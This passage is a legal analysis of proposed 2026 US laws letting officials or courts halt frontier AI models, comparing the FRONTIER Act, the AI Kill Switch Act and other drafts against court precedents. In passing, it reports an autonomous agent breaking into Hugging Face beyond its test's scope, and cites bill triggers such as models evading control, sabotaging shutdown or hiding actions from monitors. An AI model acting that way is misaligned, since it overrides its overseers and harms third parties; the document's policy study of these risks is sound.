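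Lower courts have continued to cancel rules for everyone since *CASA*, as Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* describes. On 13 October 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to end the practice, or at least to make judges treat it as optional. According to WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court* (2026), Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett have expressed doubts about the practice, while Kavanaugh has defended it. Roberts once joked about how often judges on his old court canceled rules. If the government wins, a customer of a halted developer could get an order protecting only that customer, which might help little if the developer kept the model offline for everyone else.

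The remedy also depends on who issues the halt. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* (2025) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own actions. Export-control decisions are exempt from the Act's judicial-review provisions. A court could therefore cancel an ordinary agency rule for everyone more easily than it could a presidential order or another Commerce letter.

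So far, *CASA* has changed less than its critics feared. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) found that 14 of the 34 nationwide injunctions issued earlier in President Trump's second term were still in effect a year after the ruling, and that courts had issued new ones in 16 more cases. The Court was interpreting a statute, so Congress could write different rules for lawsuits over AI halts. It could send every challenge to one court, set a deadline for a decision, and specify whether a ruling for one developer protects the others.

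## The AI halt bills of 2026 tested against the rulings

A US House bill introduced on 23 July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), would write some of these rules for AI halts. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, and would send lawsuits over those orders to one court on a fast schedule. The bill's main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the House the same day. It would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

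Neither bill has got far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists H.R. 9925 as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. H.R. 9917 was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that fails by then has to start again in a Congress with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities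 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in AI legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte, so the July text is best read as a first draft.

### What the Secretary of Commerce would have to find

Under section 8, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* has "50+", but a court would follow the bill.) The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

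- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

If the Secretary makes that finding, she may suspend or restrict the model's "development, deployment, or internal use". Because the bill names these powers, it avoids the objection that defeated the eviction ban and the student debt plan. No judge would have to decide whether a general phrase like "other measures" covers stopping a training run. The bill also makes frontier AI part of the Commerce Department's job, whereas OSHA could not claim vaccination as part of its own. Its list of dangers gives the Secretary far more guidance than Michigan's 1945 act gave the governor.

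The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if the disaster is far off, though most readers would take "imminent" to mean that the disaster is close. If a model on sale today could foreseeably help someone build a biological weapon in two years, the risk arguably exists now. On that reading, "imminent" excludes almost nothing. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant the word to exclude something, and after *Loper Bright* the judge would settle the question without deferring to the Secretary. Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

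Wisconsin's health department tried to confine a whole state with a single order. The Secretary could not stop all training above a computing threshold that way, because each of her orders must name a developer and a model. She would need a separate finding for every company. That requirement makes her orders easier to defend, but it keeps her from responding quickly to a danger that several developers' models share.

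### Findings, deadlines and renewals

The bill requires the Secretary to put her finding in writing, with its factual basis and her main reasons. Judges could therefore compare her reasons with her evidence, which Michigan's 1945 act made difficult. She must also attach a technical assessment, but only if she has already published methods for making one, which gives her an incentive not to publish any. The Atlantic Council instead recommends that Commerce publish its criteria for restricting a model, including the capabilities that trigger a review, and that Congress put those criteria into law.

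The bill also doesn't require a finding that a milder order would fail. The Secretary may limit an order to certain users, uses or means of access, but she doesn't have to consider doing so. That omission would hurt the government most in a free-speech case.

In an emergency, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" before making the full finding. She first gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but if the danger leaves no time for that, she can skip the notice and explain why in writing. This answers the *Palm* dissenters' worry that even an emergency rule takes too long to make.

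Suppose she serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and she must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer waits until the last day, her decision is due by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after it began. If the developer requests a hearing sooner, the order can lapse sooner, because it ends seven days after her decision. She can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only after ruling on the hearing request. If she misses the deadline for that ruling, the halt may lapse. A final order issued on 14 April would last 90 days, until 13 July, so the developer could face 134 days of restrictions before she had to make a fresh finding.

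She could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were "materially different". This resembles the rule in *Fabick*, but adds a version of the dissenters' exception for changed conditions. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not escape a halt by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. It would also normally cover the developer's later models if they were trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs.

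The Secretary may extend a final order any number of times, by up to 90 days each time, if she makes a new finding on the current facts. This is a weaker check than the legislative approval that governors needed in Wisconsin and Michigan, because the Secretary makes the finding herself. Congress could not safely reserve a legislative veto over halts, but it could cap the total length of each halt at, say, a year, after which only a new law could continue it.

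The Secretary must send Congress a copy of every order within three days and report on her use of the power at least twice a year. Officials with legislative support did better in the COVID cases, and prompt reports would give Congress a chance to support an order or object to it. But she has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so the public might learn of a provisional halt only from the developer.

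### A gap in judicial review

At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information she relied on. This would be a real improvement, since Anthropic complained in June that it had received only verbal evidence. She must also show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a fairly low standard. The Secretary or a hearing officer she chooses runs the hearing, so the developer has to persuade the department that issued the order.

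The developer would have a better chance in court, but no court may review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If she lets the provisional order lapse or withdraws it early, no court can ever review it. The Commerce Department's June order lasted 18 days. If it had been a provisional order under section 8, Anthropic would have received reasons and perhaps a hearing, but no ruling from a judge.

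The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue immediately that Congress had delegated too much power. It is much less clear whether the developer could argue that the Secretary had halted its model because its chief executive criticized the president, since that claim challenges the order and not the law. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must make its intent clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims. A judge might rely on that rule to hear the retaliation claim. Congress would do better to extend the exception to "any order under this section".

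After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. Having one court avoids the scattered lawsuits filed against OSHA's rule. The judge would apply the familiar test of whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but may suspend the order "only if the court determines" that it fails that test. This wording seems to require an actual decision first, which would make interim relief harder to get than in the vaccine cases, where the Supreme Court could stay OSHA's rule because the challengers were likely to win.

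The criminal penalties make the gap more serious. Anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, including a provisional one, could face a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let the government prosecute people for breaking wartime price controls even though the defendants could not dispute the controls at trial. The Court allowed this because they could have challenged the controls earlier in a special court. A developer under a provisional order would have no comparable way to challenge it. Congress could fix this by allowing an immediate challenge, even if it told judges to leave the order in force unless the government's case was very weak.

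### The exclusivity clause and the steel mills

Federal officials, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. No other law would authorize such an order unless it expressly referred to section 8. Although the bill is about dangerous AI, this clause takes options away from the government. *Youngstown* shows why a developer would want the clause and how a court would use it.

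In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, so President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 already let the president ask a federal court to suspend a dangerous strike for up to 80 days. While writing that law, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3.

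Justice Black's majority opinion held that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's concurrence, which ranked presidential power by what Congress had done. A president is strongest when Congress has authorized his action. When Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight" where the answer may depend on circumstances. His power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can rely only on powers that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put the seizure in this group because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such crises.

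A president who orders an AI halt today without specific authority from Congress can claim to be acting in the zone of twilight. If Congress passed section 8, the power of a president who ignored its procedures would be at its lowest ebb. A narrow statute can therefore weaken claims to broader power while making the power it grants more secure.

Congress tried this before in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which made its own procedures the exclusive way to wiretap for foreign intelligence inside the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration wiretapped outside those procedures and argued that Congress had permitted this when it authorized the use of military force. Section 8 blocks that kind of argument by requiring any other law to mention it by name. A later Congress could still override the requirement, because one Congress cannot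 bind the next.

The clause also makes it easier for a developer to challenge an order in court. An order that evades section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue over it in Washington. Under current export law, a company may have to show that Commerce's misreading of the statute was obvious. But only a frontier developer could sue under the clause, so it would not have helped Legion, the customer that challenged the June order.

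The exclusivity clause's main weakness is that it depends on the government's stated reason. It would not cover the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which rested on other grounds. It might not even stop another export-control letter. If Commerce claimed that a jailbreak could cause $200 million in damage, it would not be alleging a catastrophic risk, so the clause would not literally apply. The developer could argue from *Youngstown* that Congress can't have meant to give officials more freedom to act against smaller dangers than against the worst ones. That is a good argument, but the developer would have to sue to establish it. A better clause would cover any order that restricts a frontier model because of what the model might do.

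### The Kill Switch Act and the other proposals

The proposals differ most in who makes the decision:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Congress, in the law itself |
| What must come first | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened | Imminent danger of harm on the same scale | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations |
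| When a judge can step in | After a final order | As soon as the developer petitions | Before the halt | When someone sues or faces charges |
| Status | In committee, under revision | In committee | Private draft | In committee |

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Kill Switch Act covers systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one way, since the Secretary may act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, but much broader in another. One kind of incident requires at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but the others have no minimum harm. They include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, concealing an action from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.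 Read literally, a loss-of-control scenario could include a chatbot issuing unauthorized refunds.

The bill requires the response to be "proportionate", so the Secretary could hardly shut down a major model over a few refunds. But her orders have no expiry date, and she doesn't have to give the developer written findings. An order "may include" stopping a system from answering users, cutting off access or shutting it down, but the bill never mentions training. An official who wanted to stop a training run would have to argue that doing so counts as shutting down the technology, which is the kind of argument that failed in the student debt case.

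Its review process is better for developers than the FRONTIER Act's. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if she doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within the first 60 days.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to a judge before halting a model. Politico first reported the draft in October, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) says the company confirmed that it was circulating the text. If the Commerce Department found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, it would have to ask the district court in Washington to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The risk would have to come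 from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could halt a model by itself. Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to Commerce.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the department that restricted its models in June, but the idea has a precedent in the Taft-Hartley procedure that Truman declined to use. In 1959 President Eisenhower used it to obtain a court order suspending another steel strike, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. Judicial approval would remove most doubts about retaliation and interim review, and judges can issue urgent orders within hours. However, a judge with no technical background might want several days to understand the evidence while the model stays online. Congress could let Commerce halt a model for 72 hours and require a judge's approval after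 that.

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Congress itself would order the pause instead of leaving the decision to officials. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders (S. 5493) and Representative Greg Casar (H.R. 10538). They would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a federal review process is working, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Because the pause would come from Congress, nobody could say that the executive had stretched an old statute, and the nondelegation doctrine would be a minor problem. The bill is more vulnerable to rights challenges, since it restricts safe and dangerous systems alike. A criminal ban must also define clearly what it forbids, which is easy with a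 computing threshold but will be harder with a superintelligence that nobody has yet built.

States could try to pass halt statutes. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. Another section would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and halts are not on that list. But a state law that halted any model without an approved audit would probably be invalid, because the section also covers required approvals. Trahan's revision would preempt only weaker state laws, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau and colleagues. Even then, a developer could argue that a state halt conflicts with a federal decision to leave the model running.

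### Would either power have reached the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted its models to find advanced ways of attacking computer systems.

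The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents inside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole breach was part of a test. The government would have a good reply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". The agent may have started inside the test, but Hugging Face's systems were outside any such environment. OpenAI might then argue that there was no loss of control, since it had asked the models to attack things. That argument seems weak, because it had not asked them to attack Hugging Face.

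The unreleased model is a bigger obstacle. The bill applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI had earned nothing from a model it had not released. If each model counts as a separate technology, even a new public model would usually not be covered until the year after its annual revenue first reached $500 million. A court might avoid that absurd result by treating all of OpenAI's models as one technology, or the government might rely on the GPT component. The bill also requires the Secretary to update its definitions by rule, which could solve the problem in advance. As written, though, the power might not have applied. The draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced the breach, which may explain the poor fit.

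The FRONTIER Act fits better. It covers development and internal use, so the model need not be on the market, and the danger can arise in a test. Its listed dangers include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Secretary would still have to connect this breach to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused harm on that scale. But the Act requires only a risk of such harm, so she could argue that an agent able to break into one technology company could next break into a hospital network or a bank. A judge would want evidence of what the agent could do, and might not be persuaded if it was built only to attack software platforms.

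She would probably have had the power for at least a few days. If OpenAI then secured its testing systems, the risk might no longer be present, in which case the Act would require her to lift the order. A sensible order would have left most of OpenAI's work alone and barred tests of hacking ability until the company put specified safeguards in place. The Act expressly permits such orders.

She would also have needed to know about the breach quickly. The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, puts that bill's reporting deadline at 72 hours.

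### Late triggers, old thresholds and individual rights

The same post objects that under the FRONTIER Act the government would learn a great deal but could act only on large events. Developers would have to report stolen model weights, a loss of control and some kinds of deception even if nobody was hurt, but none of these would be enough for a halt. The objection is partly mistaken, because the Secretary can act on a risk before any harm occurs, and small incidents may be good evidence of a large risk. But it is right about medium-sized dangers. If a model is likely to cause $300 million in damage and no more, section 8 gives her no power to act. Congress could add a milder power for these dangers, such as a 14-day order to disable one function when a model threatens 10 lives or $100 million in damage. A limited, short-term power should be easier to defend than a lower threshold for a full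 halt.

Computing thresholds can also go out of date, and the FRONTIER Act makes this worse. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise that number but never lower it. Suppose engineers find ways each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing. A dangerous model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶ next year, which is already outside the law, and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. The bill tells officials to consider improvements in efficiency, but then allows them to move the threshold only in the direction that makes the problem worse. (Its cross-references are also wrong. They point to lettered subsections, while the definitions have numbers.)

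The Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in computing costs would also exclude more models as chips become cheaper, but the Secretary could adjust the definition every year. The simplest solution is to let officials raise or lower the threshold, and to drop it for halts.

A developer can claim that a particular order violates its rights, however the statute is drafted. In Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's measures, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government told every federal agency to stop using the company's products permanently and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the record behind these measures "slim". A halt statute should not protect a government that punishes a critic on a slim record,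 and it can make such a case less likely by requiring written findings.

The FRONTIER Act could do more here. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official responsible for the field, but may ignore the advice. Congress could require the Under Secretary to write an opinion for the court record, and require the Secretary to explain why she spared any comparable model. These requirements would delay an honest Secretary only slightly, and would give a developer who suspected retaliation documents to cite in court.

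### A drafting checklist

| The statute should | Ruling or dispute behind it | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name every permitted order, including a stop to training | Evictions, student debt | Yes | Training not named |
| Describe the danger and say how soon it must be likely | Michigan's 1945 act | Danger yes, timing no | Most incidents need no minimum harm |
| Require written findings based on published test methods | Michigan's 1945 act, June order | Findings yes, methods optional | No |
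| Require a reason why a milder order would fail | Worship limits | No | "Proportionate" action only |
| Allow an immediate order that soon expires | *Palm* | Yes, 45 days | Immediate, but no expiry |
| Limit both restarts and total length | *Fabick* | Restarts only | No |
| Cover modified versions of the model | *Fabick* | Yes | No |
| Let the developer reach a court within days | June order | No | Yes |
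| Say whether a ruling for one challenger protects others | *CASA* | No | No |
| Rule out improvised orders, whatever the size of the danger | *Youngstown*, June order | Catastrophic risks only | No |
| Let thresholds fall as well as rise | Faster training methods | No | Yes |
| Decide who pays if the danger proves false | Closed businesses | No | No |
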